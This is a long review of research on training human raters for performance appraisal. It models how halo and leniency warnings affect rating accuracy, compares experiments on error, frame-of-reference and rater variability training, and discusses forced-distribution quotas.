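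The average squared error is now 0.5 + 0.25 + (k − 0.5)². The 0.5 comes from the wrong impression and does not depend on k, so spreading the scores does not change it. A rater with a k of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.75. The dimensions correlate at .86 in this rater's scores, above the true correlation of .67, so the scores contain illusory halo. If the rater spreads the scores until the correlation is exactly .67, k rises to 0.87 and the average squared error rises to 0.88.

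The managers in the 1975 workshop experiment who rated a candidate higher after reading a favourable folder made this sort of error. Telling them to separate the education score further from the other scores would not have shown them that the folder was misleading. They needed to move all the scores up or down, which required better evidence about the candidate or a reason to distrust the evidence they had.

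### Removing halo by formula

Psychologists argued over a related problem in the early 1980s, after Landy, Vance, Barnes-Farrell and Steele proposed using partial correlation to remove the overall rating from the dimension ratings. Murphy, Hulin and Harvey criticized the method in 1982. Murphy's *Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) argued that the method implies specific qualities should be unrelated to overall performance, and that it inevitably removes some of the true score.

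In the model, if a rater has a k of 1 and a correct general impression, the overall rating equals the general level. Removing the overall rating from the dimension ratings therefore removes two thirds of the variance in the true scores. The correlation between the dimensions falls from .50 to 0, although the true correlation is .67, and correlational accuracy falls from .87 to .41. The purified ratings would follow the true scores better than the originals only if the error in the general impression had a variance of more than 7, which is seven times the variance of the real differences in general level.

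But the purified ratings that Landy's method produces correlate at .71 with the specific part of each true score, compared with .50 before the removal. An employer can therefore use them to see more clearly which employees are unusually good at one thing relative to their own general level. They are nearly useless for choosing whom to promote, because they leave out the general level.

Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982), in *Statistical control of halo*, replied to the critics' methodological points and suggested ways to estimate the expected correlations between dimensions more accurately. That would fix the method if it worked, but it means estimating true halo, which is hard to do without true scores.

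*Control of Halo Error* (1985) repeated the objection that the method may remove true variance, and proposed multiple regression instead, with halo as a suppressor variable. A suppressor is a variable that improves a prediction mainly by cancelling irrelevant variation in another variable. The advantage of regression is that the data decide how much of the overall rating to subtract. In the model, with k at 1 and v as the variance of the error in the general impression, the best estimate of a true score, measuring everything from the group's average, is:

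0.5 × dimension rating + (1/(1 + v) − 0.5) × overall rating

When the impression is correct, v is 0 and the overall rating has a weight of +0.5, so the researcher should add it in. The weight is 0 at a v of 1 and turns negative only when the errors in raters' impressions vary more than the ratees themselves. Complete removal, a weight of −0.5, is never quite right. To find the weights, though, a researcher needs true scores or some other outside measure of performance to predict.

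### Leniency and the middle of the scale

For leniency, suppose a group's true average on a 7-point scale is 5.5 and a rater's average is 5.6. The squared error of the average is 0.01. By the usual measure, distance above the scale midpoint of 4, the rater is lenient by 1.6 points. If the rater heeds the trainer's warning and lowers the average to 4.0, the squared error rises to 2.25. Correlational accuracy stays the same if the rater lowers every rating by the same amount.

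Here too, the advice helps some raters. If the same group deserved an average of 4.5, moving from 5.6 to 4.0 would reduce the squared error from 1.21 to 0.25. The move reduces the error whenever the true average is below 4.8, halfway between the old and new averages.

Pulling ratees' scores towards a common centre can reduce error, but pulling them towards the wrong centre can increase it. Suppose that the rater's impressions of the ratees' general levels have an error variance of 0.5. Pulling every ratee a third of the way towards the group's average cuts the squared error of those levels from 0.50 to 0.33. If the group's average is 5.5 and the rater pulls towards the scale's midpoint of 4 instead, scores drop by half a point on average and the squared error rises to 0.58. The distinction that Saal and colleagues drew between central tendency and range restriction therefore matters in practice,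 because a rater can have good reason to bunch scores around the group's average but not around the scale's midpoint.

### What the model assumes

The least realistic assumption is that each ratee's mean is known exactly. If the form has only four dimensions, some noise remains in the average, and the squared errors at a k of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 become 0.31, 0.50 and 1.06 instead of 0.25, 0.50 and 1.25. The best k is still 0.5, and spreading the scores still increases the error, though by less.

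The raters in the model also behave as if they knew how reliable their readings were. Real raters do not know this and may be overconfident. Their estimate of reliability need not be exact, though, because any k between 0.2 and 0.8 keeps the squared error within 0.09 of the minimum. If the errors are normally distributed, the results also hold for distance accuracy, with average distances of 0.40, 0.56 and 0.89 when k is 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

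A more important assumption is that someone uses a single rater's scores alone. Averaging across independent raters reduces noise, but not a shared habit of understating differences. With three raters, the average of their unaltered readings is as accurate as the average of their ratings at a k of 0.5, and with four or more it is more accurate. An organization that averages ten people's ratings might therefore reasonably ask each of them to report differences as they see them, and pull the scores closer together itself afterwards if needed, but it would still have no reason to ask for differences they did not see.

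Another assumption of the model is that trainees respond to a warning about halo by raising k or inventing differences. They might instead watch more carefully, which would lower the noise, or soon forget the warning.

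## What the experiments found about accuracy after error training

People who have reviewed the experiments disagree about how error training affects rating accuracy. According to *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*, it has "virtually no effect." Stamoulis wrote in 1990 that it usually lowers accuracy. The reviews differ partly because the experiments compared error training with different alternatives and measured accuracy in different ways.

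### Less halo and no clear gain

Borman's 1975 experiment was one of the first to look at accuracy as well as halo. Ninety managers made ratings before and after a short lecture against clustering their scores. Stamoulis explains that Borman measured accuracy, which he called validity, by correlating the managers' average ratings with a set of "true" scores for each dimension. Halo fell after the lecture, but the correlations showed no clear change.

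This test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the "true" scores came from the managers' own ratings before the lecture. A manager who later corrected a mistake the others shared would have moved further from the "true" scores. The experiment shows that a few minutes of advice can change the pattern of ratings, but it provides little evidence about whether they became more accurate.

Borman's second experiment, *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), fixed this problem by using the videotapes and expert ratings described earlier. Borman randomly assigned 123 students to ten groups, one for each combination of five rating formats with or without training. All the students rated actors in both the recruiter and manager jobs.

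The training followed the workshop of Latham and colleagues. The trainer showed trainees ratings that avoided the error and explained the reasons for them. Halo fell significantly, though unevenly across the two jobs, but accuracy did not improve. The rating format affected accuracy, and the best format differed between the two jobs.

This is better evidence than the 1975 result, but although the experiment found no improvement, it could have missed a modest gain or loss. About 60 students received the training and about 60 did not. An experiment of that size has roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, and it will usually miss a difference half as large.

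Borman concluded that trainers should aim at accuracy directly. Stamoulis reports that Borman advised teaching raters a common vocabulary for what they observe and getting them to agree on how much each behaviour matters. He added that the agreed standards should also be correct, since raters can agree on a mistake.

Neither experiment shows whether working supervisors, who have more at stake than students, would respond differently. Heneman recruited 87 supervisors from a utility company in the western United States. One group had error training, one had training in how to observe behaviour, and one heard a general overview of performance appraisal. Half the supervisors rated how often a person did certain things, and the other half rated the person's traits.

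Heneman expected supervisors trained in observation to rate more accurately than those trained to avoid errors, but found no support for this. The only clear difference, which he had not predicted, was that supervisors rated traits more accurately than behaviours. With about 29 supervisors for each kind of training, however, he could reliably detect only large differences, of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more. He called his conclusions tentative because of the study's methodological limitations. His result gives no sign that error training improves accuracy, but it is too imprecise to show whether the training lowers it.

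### Pulakos's four groups

In an experiment published in 1984, Pulakos set out to separate the effects of error training from those of accuracy training. She randomly assigned 108 students to four groups of 27. One group had the error training described earlier, one had accuracy training, one had both, and one had no training. All the students then rated six of Borman's videotaped managers on five dimensions.

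In accuracy training, the trainer went through the rating form with the students and gave examples of what a manager would have to do to earn each score on each dimension. The students then scored the same two practice tapes as the error group. The trainer asked which of the manager's actions a student had in mind, rather than whether the student's scores were too similar, and the group compared those actions with the descriptions on the form.

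The group that received both kinds of training had the same hour and a half as the others, so the trainer combined the main elements of the two programmes into one session. Pulakos worried that a longer session would give these students more practice, and that she would then not know whether the practice or the content had helped them.

The second row of the results table shows correlational accuracy on the z scale, which stretches correlations so that researchers can average them. The third row shows these averages converted back into ordinary correlations.

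| Measure | No training | Error training | Accuracy training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from true scores | 1.33 | 1.22 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Correlational accuracy (z) | .82 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.01 |
| Correlational accuracy (correlation) | .68 | .77 | .84 | .77 |
| Spread of scores within a ratee | .95 | 1.30 | .90 | 1.18 |
| Correlation between dimensions, above the true figure (z) | .50 | .05 | .40 | .11 |
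| Mean rating minus true mean | +.27 | +.38 | −.01 | −.03 |

Error training reduced halo, as intended. The students who had it spread their scores much more widely across dimensions than the untrained students did. The training had no significant effect on leniency, although the trainer had warned against that too, and these students still rated the managers about a third of a point too high.

The effect of error training on accuracy depends on the measure. Ratings by students who had only error training matched the true order of the managers significantly better than untrained students' ratings did, with a correlation of .77 against .68. Their ratings were also closer to the true scores, with an average distance of 1.22 points on a 7-point scale against 1.33, but with groups of this size that difference could easily be due to chance.

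Accuracy training was better than error training on both measures, but students did worse when the trainer combined the two than with accuracy training alone. Correlational accuracy fell from 1.22 to 1.01 on the z scale, a loss of about half the gain from accuracy training over no training. Average distance rose from 0.92 to 1.06, a loss of about a third of the gain, though Pulakos did not find this second loss statistically significant.

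Error training helped students who would otherwise have had no training, by one measure, and harmed students who were already learning what the scores meant. Pulakos gave two possible explanations for the harm. The first was that the session contained too much material. Students in the combined group had to take in twice as much in the same time. In trial runs of accuracy training, students had been unable to learn seven dimensions in an hour and a half, so she had cut the form to five.

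Her second explanation was that error training had distracted the students, as she had expected it to. Comments from several students who had both kinds of training support this. They said they had deliberately spread out their ratings to avoid the errors, though they would have preferred to rate certain managers more uniformly.

Pulakos did not count these students or identify the ratings they changed, so we cannot tell from their reports how much accuracy they lost. But the reports are the most direct evidence in these experiments that error training can override a rater's own judgment. The students in Bernardin and Pence's experiment had shown the same pattern of scores, but there is no report that they knowingly departed from their own opinion.

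The scores cannot show which explanation is right, as Pulakos acknowledged. The combined group learned almost all of the lesson about errors, since their scores were nearly as spread out as those of the students who had only error training. If they were short of time, they lost some of what they would have learned about the dimensions. Giving the combined group a longer session, while the other groups spent the extra time on an unrelated subject, could test whether time was the problem.

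### Matching the true correlation without matching the scores

The fifth row of the table compares the correlations between dimensions in the students' ratings with those in the true scores. Pulakos is inconsistent about what a positive figure means. In her account of the method, it means that the ratings are less correlated than the true scores, but in her results it means that they are more correlated. The second reading must be right, because students with high figures on this measure also varied little in their ratings of each ratee (the two measures correlated at −.77).

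On that reading, the students who had only error training reproduced the true correlations almost exactly. The correlations were too high by .50 on the z scale for the untrained students and by .40 for the accuracy-trained students. A trainer who knew how much true halo the tapes contained, but not the scores themselves, would have judged the error-trained students the best of the four groups and the accuracy-trained students almost the worst. Yet the accuracy-trained students were the most accurate by both measures.

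This fits the calculation in the previous section, in which the most accurate rater's scores showed more halo than the true scores. The measurements for each student are imprecise because the correlations were based on only six managers. But the differences between the groups are large and go against the idea that the right amount of halo indicates accurate scores.

When Pulakos looked at all 108 students together, those with more excess halo, meaning correlations further above the true figures, gave ratings somewhat further from the true scores (r = .24). The ordinary measure of halo, the spread of ratings within each ratee, had almost no relation to either measure of accuracy.

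### Supervisors who became less accurate

The clearest loss of accuracy among people who rate others for a living comes from *Improving the Accuracy of Performance Evaluations*, Hedge's 1982 dissertation, which he and his adviser Michael Kavanagh published as an article in 1988. Hedge trained one group of supervisors to avoid rating errors, another to observe behaviour, and a third to decide on a rating, and left a control group untrained. He measured halo, leniency, range restriction and accuracy before and after the training.

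Supervisors who had error training made fewer errors afterwards, but their ratings became less accurate. The other two programmes improved accuracy, while errors stayed the same or increased. Stamoulis describes these gains as limited. He adds that the published article used a correlational measure of accuracy, and that the supervisors who learned to observe showed more halo after their training.

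An employer that had judged the three programmes by halo and leniency would therefore have chosen the one that made its supervisors less accurate. Hedge's design is also stronger than most of the others. His raters were supervisors, and he had ratings from before the training, so initial differences between the groups are less of a concern. The main limitation is that a correlational measure does not capture any improvement from correcting leniency.

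### Worse on strengths and weaknesses, better on the average

Stamoulis measured these two effects separately. In his study, 129 students rated videotaped job interviewers on six dimensions, such as building rapport and asking relevant questions. They rated three interviews before training and three different ones after. Forty-five had error training, 41 had frame-of-reference training, and 43 were in a control group.

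In the error training, the trainer defined halo and leniency and told the students to avoid them by spreading their ratings across dimensions and lowering their ratings. The students evidently learned this, since they correctly answered an average of 8.31 out of ten questions about rating errors, compared with 4.09 for students in the other two groups.

The control group saw the same taped examples, practised on the same three interviews and discussed their ratings, but heard a lecture on job satisfaction instead of one on errors. Comparing these students with the error-trained students therefore comes close to isolating the effect of the advice about errors from that of the rest of the training.

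The experiment used Cronbach's four components of accuracy, on which a lower score means greater accuracy. One of them, differential accuracy, is how well raters pick out each interviewer's strengths and weaknesses. On this component, the error-trained students, who had been told to spread their scores, scored .711 after training, significantly worse than the control students' .556. The frame-of-reference group scored .497.

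The order was different on elevation, the gap between a rater's overall average and the true one. The error-trained students had the smallest gap at .414, compared with .570 for the frame-of-reference students and .626 for the control students. Part of this advantage may come from differences that existed before the training, since the error group's own improvement was not statistically significant. But the error group still did better than the others when Stamoulis adjusted for those differences.

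Lowering the ratings to avoid leniency brought the students' averages closer to the reference scores, but spreading them out to avoid halo made each profile less accurate. Whether error training helps therefore depends on the purpose of the ratings. An employer that wants to know whether a department is performing above a fixed standard would prefer the error-trained raters, while an employee who wants to know what to work on would be better served by most other raters.

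Stamoulis also predicted that error training would reduce the accuracy of raters whose standards already matched the usual ones, but not that of raters with eccentric standards, who had less accuracy to lose. The predicted pattern did not appear. But he had sorted the students with a personality questionnaire, and when the control students took it again about two weeks later, fewer than half fell into the same category, so the questionnaire was too unreliable for the result to show much either way.

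### Why the results differ

The untrained students in Pulakos's experiment rated the six tapes without any preparation. The error-trained students had already used the form on two other managers, seen everyone's scores on a flipchart, and heard their classmates name each manager's strengths and weaknesses. Any of this could have improved their ratings, so the gain in correlational accuracy that she found after error training may have come from practice.

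Stamoulis's results support this explanation. In his experiment, the control students, who had practised without any advice about errors or any correct scores, did about as well on differential accuracy as the frame-of-reference students. He concluded that examples and practice alone help raters with this component. If so, error training combines useful practice with harmful advice, and a comparison with untrained raters shows only their combined effect.

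Differences in practice also make it harder to compare error training with other programmes. Cotten describes a 1984 experiment by McIntyre, Smith and Hassett in which frame-of-reference training produced more accurate ratings than either error training or no training. The frame-of-reference trainees practised and received feedback, while the error trainees had a lecture and a short discussion. The experiment is good evidence for the frame-of-reference programme as a whole, but it does not show that error training makes raters less accurate.

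The performances may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. Stamoulis built each of his two- or three-minute interviews around two behaviours that were both effective, both average or both ineffective. Each interviewer was therefore probably about equally good on most dimensions, and raters who followed the advice to spread their scores would have invented differences. Borman's managers, whom Pulakos's students rated, were mostly uneven, and some had very different true scores on different dimensions, so spreading the scores is a better policy for them. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving the same training to raters of even and uneven performers.

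Another possible explanation is that the reference scores differ. Stamoulis used the average ratings of 193 students from the same pool as his trainees. He argued that frame-of-reference training is supposed to teach the standards of a particular group, and 193 raters give a much more stable average than the 27 in Bernardin and Pence's experiment. But Heneman's objection to Bernardin and Pence's target scores applies here too, because if the 193 students shared a halo, error-trained students who resisted it would appear to lose accuracy.

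Both experiments that took their reference scores from students found that error-trained raters were less accurate than a comparison group on at least one measure. Borman and Pulakos used expert ratings and found no loss from error training alone. This pattern rests on four experiments that differed in many other ways, and losses also appeared among Hedge's supervisors and in Pulakos's combined group, so they are not confined to experiments with student reference scores. The pattern is still a reason to treat the losses measured against student scores with some caution.

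### Error training as part of a larger programme

Pulakos's combined group raises the question of whether adding error training to a better programme always lowers accuracy. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* (Rosales Sánchez, Díaz-Cabrera and Hernández-Fernaud, 2019) suggests that it does not. The researchers trained 85 psychology students in one experiment and 42 employees in another, and compared their ratings of an office worker on video with those of expert judges.

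The 85 students formed five groups of 15 to 19. One group learned the dimensions of performance and a common standard, one learned to observe, one learned about rating errors, one had training in all three, and one had no training. The students rated the worker before the training, immediately after it, and a month later. They rated how well the worker did the tasks of the job and how helpful the worker was to colleagues and the organization. Psychologists call this helpfulness citizenship performance.

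Error training increased the students' knowledge of rating biases, but the group that had the full programme gave the task performance ratings closest to the experts'. The students' ratings of citizenship did not vary with the type of training, although employees who had the full programme also rated citizenship more accurately.

Here a programme that included error training did best, which suggests that a trainer can warn raters about halo without cancelling the benefits of teaching them a standard. The result does not show that the warning helped, because the full programme also included observation training, which the group that learned the common standard did not have, and no group had everything except the error training. The groups were also small, and the researchers formed them according to when students were available, without random assignment. Pulakos's comparison is a better test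 of the effect of adding error training because her combined group differed from her accuracy group only in that training.

In both this experiment and Stamoulis's, people learned what the trainer taught them about errors, and the trainers could have shown this with a test. But neither group became more accurate than its comparison group at telling one dimension from another. So a good score on a test of rating errors is no better proof of accurate rating than a fall in halo.

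### Average effects across studies

Woehr and Huffcutt combined the results of earlier experiments in a 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*. They sorted the training into error training, training in the dimensions of performance, frame-of-reference training and training in observation. For each kind, they measured the effects on halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy as *d*, the difference between trained and untrained raters in standard deviations.

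Rosales Sánchez and colleagues report average effects on rating accuracy of .83 for frame-of-reference training and .77 for training in observation, which are large by common rules of thumb. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated the analysis with more than four times as many studies and still found frame-of-reference training effective, but with a smaller average effect of .50.

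Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, citing Woehr and Huffcutt, say that reducing biases can make raters less accurate, depending on what the training focuses on. If some programmes raise accuracy and others lower it, the average effect of error training could be small or even positive even though some raters became less accurate.

Pulakos's data show how this can happen within a single experiment. From her averages and standard deviations for distance accuracy, we can work out effects on the same scale as Woehr and Huffcutt's:

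| Comparison | Effect on distance accuracy (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy training against no training | +1.95 |
| Error training against no training | +0.47 |
| Error training added to accuracy training | −0.90 |

The effect of error training is positive in the second row and negative in the third, although the trainer taught the same lesson about errors to students from the same course. With 27 students in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the +0.47 effect runs from about −0.1 to +1.0. A meta-analysis comparing training with no training would include only the positive effect.

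### How strong is "can lower"?

The next table sets out what each experiment compared error training with, which matters as much as the result.

| Experiment | Raters | Comparison | Accuracy after error training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borman, 1975 | 90 managers | Their own earlier ratings | No clear change |
| Borman, 1979 | 123 students | No training | No gain |
| Bernardin and Pence, 1980 | 72 students | No training | Lower |
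| Hedge | Supervisors | No training | Lower |
| Pulakos | 108 students | No training | Higher by correlation, no clear change by distance |
| Pulakos | The same students | Accuracy training alone | Lower by correlation, no significant change by distance |
| Heneman | 87 supervisors | Observation training or a general talk | No predicted difference |
| Stamoulis | 129 students | The same practice without the advice | Lower on strengths and weaknesses, better on the overall average |

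Four experiments, which included both students and supervisors, found a loss on some measure of accuracy, so error training can lower accuracy. The evidence doesn't show that it usually does. Two of the four losses depend on reference scores from students, a third appeared only when the trainer added error training to a better method, and three other experiments found no clear change.

The evidence that error training raises accuracy is weaker. The table shows two gains: Pulakos's increase in correlational accuracy, which practice could explain, and Stamoulis's improvement in the overall average, which probably came from telling students to lower their ratings. The fall in halo is the most reliable result in this literature. It appeared in both of Borman's experiments, in Bernardin and Pence's, in Hedge's and in Pulakos's, but the raters did not come significantly closer to the true scores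 in any of them.

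## Which instructions do the harm

Error training lowered accuracy in some experiments and not in others, perhaps partly because trainers taught different things under the same name. A session can include any of four instructions:

- Aim for a certain distribution of scores, for instance by giving fewer high scores or by avoiding similar scores across dimensions.
- Do not let one impression of a person decide every score.
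- Look for specific behaviour before scoring.
- Learn what performance earns each score.

According to Rosales Sánchez and colleagues, Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, found that the effect of error training on accuracy depends on the training's main focus. The individual experiments suggest that instructions about the distribution of ratings cause most of the harm.

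### Warnings about patterns and warnings about cases

Bernardin's 1978 training taught students to recognize patterns in ratings. The trainer defined leniency, halo and central tendency, showed graphs of each, and had the students practise spotting them. In the 1975 workshop of Latham and colleagues, managers instead scored a candidate shown on tape and then discussed how a particular detail had misled them.

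Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, separates error training from frame-of-reference training and counts the 1975 workshop as an early form of frame-of-reference training. But Sinclair (2000), in *Differentiating Rater Accuracy Training Programs*, calls the workshop the original error training and says it taught raters to vary their scores more. Raczynski's label fits the workshop's exercises better, although the managers did not learn what performance earns which score, which was part of the training Bernardin and Buckley later proposed.

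Raczynski's distinction helps to sort the experiments that measured accuracy:

| Experiment | What the trainer told raters | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Bernardin and Pence, 1980 | Which score distributions are desirable | Lower |
| Stamoulis, 1990 | Lower your ratings and spread them across dimensions | Lower on strengths and weaknesses, better on the overall average |
| Borman, 1975 | Do not rate a person at the same level on every dimension | No clear change |
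| Borman, 1979 | How a particular performance could lead a rater into an error | No gain |

Both losses followed advice about patterns, as did the loss that Pulakos found when she added error training to accuracy training. The only experiment in the table that used cases found no loss. Raczynski questions that experiment's measure of accuracy, because the experts used a different rating scale from the five that the students used. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a correlation compares how two sets of scores order people and does not require the same scale. Still, we cannot conclude much from one experiment.

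Raczynski also notes that students in Bernardin and Pence's experiment rated two instructors on 13 dimensions, which helps explain the loss of accuracy. A student who thought one instructor was good at almost everything, but had just learned that uniform scores look wrong, could vary the 13 scores without thinking any further about the instructor.

Advice about distributions can also help. *Rater Training and Rating Accuracy* (Stamoulis and Hauenstein, 1993) reports an experiment much like Stamoulis's, with four kinds of training. Error-trained students were again the most accurate on elevation, the overall average. Telling raters to lower their scores amounts to a claim about the group, and a trainer who knows the group's true average could simply tell them what it is. But a trainer who has not seen the ratees has no basis for telling raters to spread each person's scores, because that is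 a claim about every ratee.

### Differences between people and differences within a person

The instruction "Vary your scores more" is ambiguous. A supervisor who has given three employees a 5 on every dimension could follow it by varying the scores between employees or between dimensions.

| What the supervisor varies | Employee | Planning | Teamwork | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores between employees | A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
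| | B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Scores between dimensions | A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| | B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| | C | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Both sets contain three 6s, three 5s and three 4s, so a chart of all the scores would look the same for each. But an employer could use only the upper set to choose whom to promote, and only the lower set to decide what training to give employees. Warnings about halo push raters to vary scores between dimensions, while warnings about central tendency mostly push them to vary scores between people.

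Spreading a person's scores around their average does not change the average, so advice to do this should harm differential accuracy (judging each person's strengths and weaknesses) more than differential elevation (judging who is better overall). Stamoulis and Hauenstein's results fit this prediction. All their groups, including the error-trained students, improved on differential elevation, but the frame-of-reference trainees had the highest differential accuracy.

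The same experiment led to a proposal for another kind of training, because frame-of-reference training had given trainees no special advantage in telling ratees apart. Sinclair argues that administrative decisions, such as whom to promote, depend on that ability. The new method, rater variability training, aims to make the differences between a rater's scores match the real differences between ratees.

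Rater variability training has much in common with frame-of-reference training. In both, trainees rate practice performances and then learn the correct scores. A frame-of-reference trainer discusses one ratee at a time on all the dimensions, while a rater variability trainer compares all the ratees on one dimension before moving to the next. The rater variability trainer does not tell raters how widely to spread their ratings, because the correct scores show how far apart the ratees should be.

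Hauenstein, Facteau and Schmidt compared the two methods in 1999. They expected rater variability training to do better on elevation and differential elevation, and frame-of-reference training to do better on stereotype accuracy, the component that concerns the group's average on each dimension. Frame-of-reference trainees did improve most on stereotype accuracy, but rater variability training showed no advantage anywhere. As Sinclair reports, the researchers offered three possible explanations:

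- They had not told the students what the ratings were for, so the students had no reason to attend to differences between people in particular.
- Cronbach's components can hide effects. With only three ratees, some differences in differential elevation disappeared once the researchers squared the errors and added them up. On differential accuracy, the opposite happened, and many small effects added up to a detectable one.
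- The three ratees were good, average and poor, so anyone could tell them apart.

Sinclair tested these explanations in a new experiment in which students rated five performances, ranging from poor through average to good. Some students believed the ratings would guide hiring, and others believed they would guide feedback. Rater variability training produced the best differential elevation when the differences between performances were finer. It also seemed to be the best method for judging average performers when the ratings were meant for hiring.

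These results support the idea that the method helps when ratees are hard to tell apart, but the advantage appeared only under some conditions. Sinclair compared several kinds of training, two purposes, five performances and more than one measure of accuracy, and with so many comparisons, a few differences are likely to appear by chance. In this experiment, the evidence that raters can learn to separate people without advice about distributions is stronger than the evidence that rater variability training beats frame-of-reference training.

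### Quotas

The case for spreading people's scores further apart is strongest when something other than the rater's judgment has narrowed them. Baker and Dismukes (2002), in *A Framework for Understanding Crew Performance Assessment Issues*, describe instructors who grade airline crews in flight simulators as repeat, debrief, standard or excellent. On several airlines' grade sheets, instructors must often explain an extreme grade in writing, but not a middle one. Baker and Dismukes suspect that the extra work discourages extreme grades, and warn that using fewer grades "throws away valuable information". An airline could fix this by asking for the same explanation with every grade. Instructors could then record the differences they already see, with no reason to invent any.

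Some employers instead use quotas, a system called forced distribution. Suppose an employer requires supervisors to give 10 percent of their staff a 5, 20 percent a 4, 40 percent a 3, 20 percent a 2 and 10 percent a 1. If all ten members of a team deserve a 4, eight will get the wrong score, including one who gets a 1, and the average error across the team will be 1.2 points. Quotas can cause errors even when the team's average matches the quota's. If all ten deserved a 3, the average error would still be 0.8 points.

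When a team is uniformly strong, the supervisor has no real differences to rank. If chance decides who gets the low ratings, about two in three of these employees will get a 1 or a 2 at least once in three years. The employer will then have records of weaknesses that the employees do not have.

Quotas can also make ratings more accurate. Suppose a team's true scores match the quota exactly, and the supervisor would otherwise give everyone a 5, for an average squared error of 5.2. If the supervisor's ranking correlates at .80 with the truth, filling the quota reduces the error to 0.48. The quota helps because it supplies the correct average and spread, which the supervisor had ignored, and because the supervisor knows a good deal about how the team members differ.

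But a quota that fits the whole organization can still be wrong for most of its small teams. Among teams of ten formed at random, about 39 percent would have exactly one person who deserves a 5, about 35 percent would have nobody who does, and 26 percent would have two or more. An employer can reduce this problem by applying the quota to hundreds of people at once, but then no single supervisor knows everyone being compared.

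A cap on high ratings, like the US government's 30 percent limit for senior executives, does less damage than a full quota. If ten executives all deserved the level just above the middle, the cap would push seven of them down to the middle. None would receive a low rating, but the other three would wrongly appear better than those seven.

### Impressions and evidence

As Stamoulis describes it, Borman's 1975 lecture told managers not to justify a general impression and not to rate someone at the same level on every dimension. The first instruction concerns how managers reason, but the second concerns only the scores, so a manager can follow it by changing a few numbers.

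The doctored folders hardly affected the scores given by managers in the 1975 workshop, which is some evidence that raters can learn to resist a misleading impression. Training that makes raters ignore irrelevant information removes a real error without requiring them to spread out their scores.

Raters who take the instruction too literally score each quality only from evidence about that quality, so they lose the information their general impression could add. In the model used earlier to calculate the best amount of spread, their average squared error is twice that of the best compromise between the specific evidence and the general impression.

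The harm is greatest when the rater has seen almost nothing relevant to a dimension and has to guess or rely on a general impression. The airline grade sheet that Baker and Dismukes reproduce lets instructors mark a behaviour as "missed" if they were too busy running the simulator to see it. This adds neither halo nor an invented difference between dimensions.

Raters who look for specific behaviour before scoring have something other than a general impression to rely on. In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) train raters in medical education to separate what a person did from what they infer about the person. They argue that untrained raters tend to merge the two into one overall impression. In their pilot programme, raters practise on short examples, rate realistic recordings, and then discuss their judgments with an expert. They report promising reliability, but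 as Baker and Dismukes point out, raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate.

The direct evidence for training in observation is mostly favourable, though Rosales Sánchez and colleagues say researchers have done little work on it. They report that Woehr and Huffcutt found a gain in rating accuracy and an average effect of .49 on how accurately raters observe.

Their own experiment did not confirm the gain in observation. They showed students an 18-minute film about a flight and gave them a checklist of 115 events that had happened and 40 that had not. The students did better each time they took the test, whatever training they had received. Practice with the test explains this better than the training.

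### What each score means

Frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters what each score means, raised accuracy by an average of .83 standard deviations in the 1994 meta-analysis and .50 in the 2012 update. Roch and colleagues found that it helped most on behavioural accuracy, which concerns the specific things a ratee did, and on Borman's correlational measure of accuracy.

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical session of about 45 minutes. Like the error-training session that Pulakos wrote, it uses a practice video and puts everyone's ratings on a whiteboard, but the trainer also explains which score the person in the video should receive on each dimension, and why.

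This training clearly improves accuracy on average, but it does not always reduce halo. Gorman and colleagues conclude from earlier research that trained raters first learn to recognize behaviour as generally positive or negative, and then assign it to a dimension. Such a rater may let the overall level influence several scores. In Pulakos's experiment, the students who had only accuracy training were the most accurate. They showed slightly more halo than untrained students when it was measured by the spread of each manager's scores, but slightly less when it was measured by the correlations between dimensions. Gorman and colleagues also cite a 2001 study by Lievens in which frame-of-reference training helped raters to tell dimensions apart.

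Raters' general impressions can still distort their memory after frame-of-reference training. Sinclair describes experiments by Sulsky and Day in which trainees "recognized" behaviour that fitted their impression of a ratee but had never happened. An employee who receives feedback based on a false memory will have good reason to dispute it. Roch and colleagues found that the training improved behavioural accuracy, which suggests that these false memories are not the usual result. Even so, a supervisor who takes notes while watching needs to rely less on memory.

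Showing raters the correct scores may improve accuracy more than explaining how to rate. *Rater training*, an experiment that separated the parts of frame-of-reference training, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy and that feedback on them improved it further. The lesson on how to rate accurately made raters agree more but did not make them more accurate than a carefully designed control group. Sinclair found that feedback on accuracy, without a lecture on how to rate, improved some kinds of accuracy.

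Discussion may not matter much either. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 essay scorers to train in groups or at their own pace, then had all of them score the same 50 essays. He expected the groups to do better, but the two methods were about equally effective.

If practice and correct scores produce most of the gain in rating accuracy, the main weakness of error training that includes practice may be that the trainer leaves out the correct scores, as Pulakos's trainer did.

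### When a warning about halo is worth keeping

A warning about halo is most useful when raters have formed an impression of someone before seeing their work, from a reference, the person's reputation, or a trainer's remark that they are a very good interviewer. That impression can be wrong for every dimension at once, so raters need to set aside the outside information rather than spread their scores across dimensions.

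Following the warning also requires separate evidence on each dimension. An editor who has read a whole report can check its facts and style separately, and may have let good style raise the accuracy score. Someone who has only skimmed the report can only follow the warning by guessing, and would do better to read it properly or leave some scores blank.

Trainees also need to see cases in which similar scores are correct. Gorman and colleagues used videos of two candidates, and experienced raters gave one of them 2.7 out of 5 on four dimensions and 3.5 on the fifth. A rater who gave this candidate 2.7 on everything would have been wrong by an average of only 0.16. Showing trainees only an uneven performer might teach them that uniform scores are always wrong. If the trainer also showed this video and gave the correct scores for both performers, trainees could learn to ask what the evidence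 supports.

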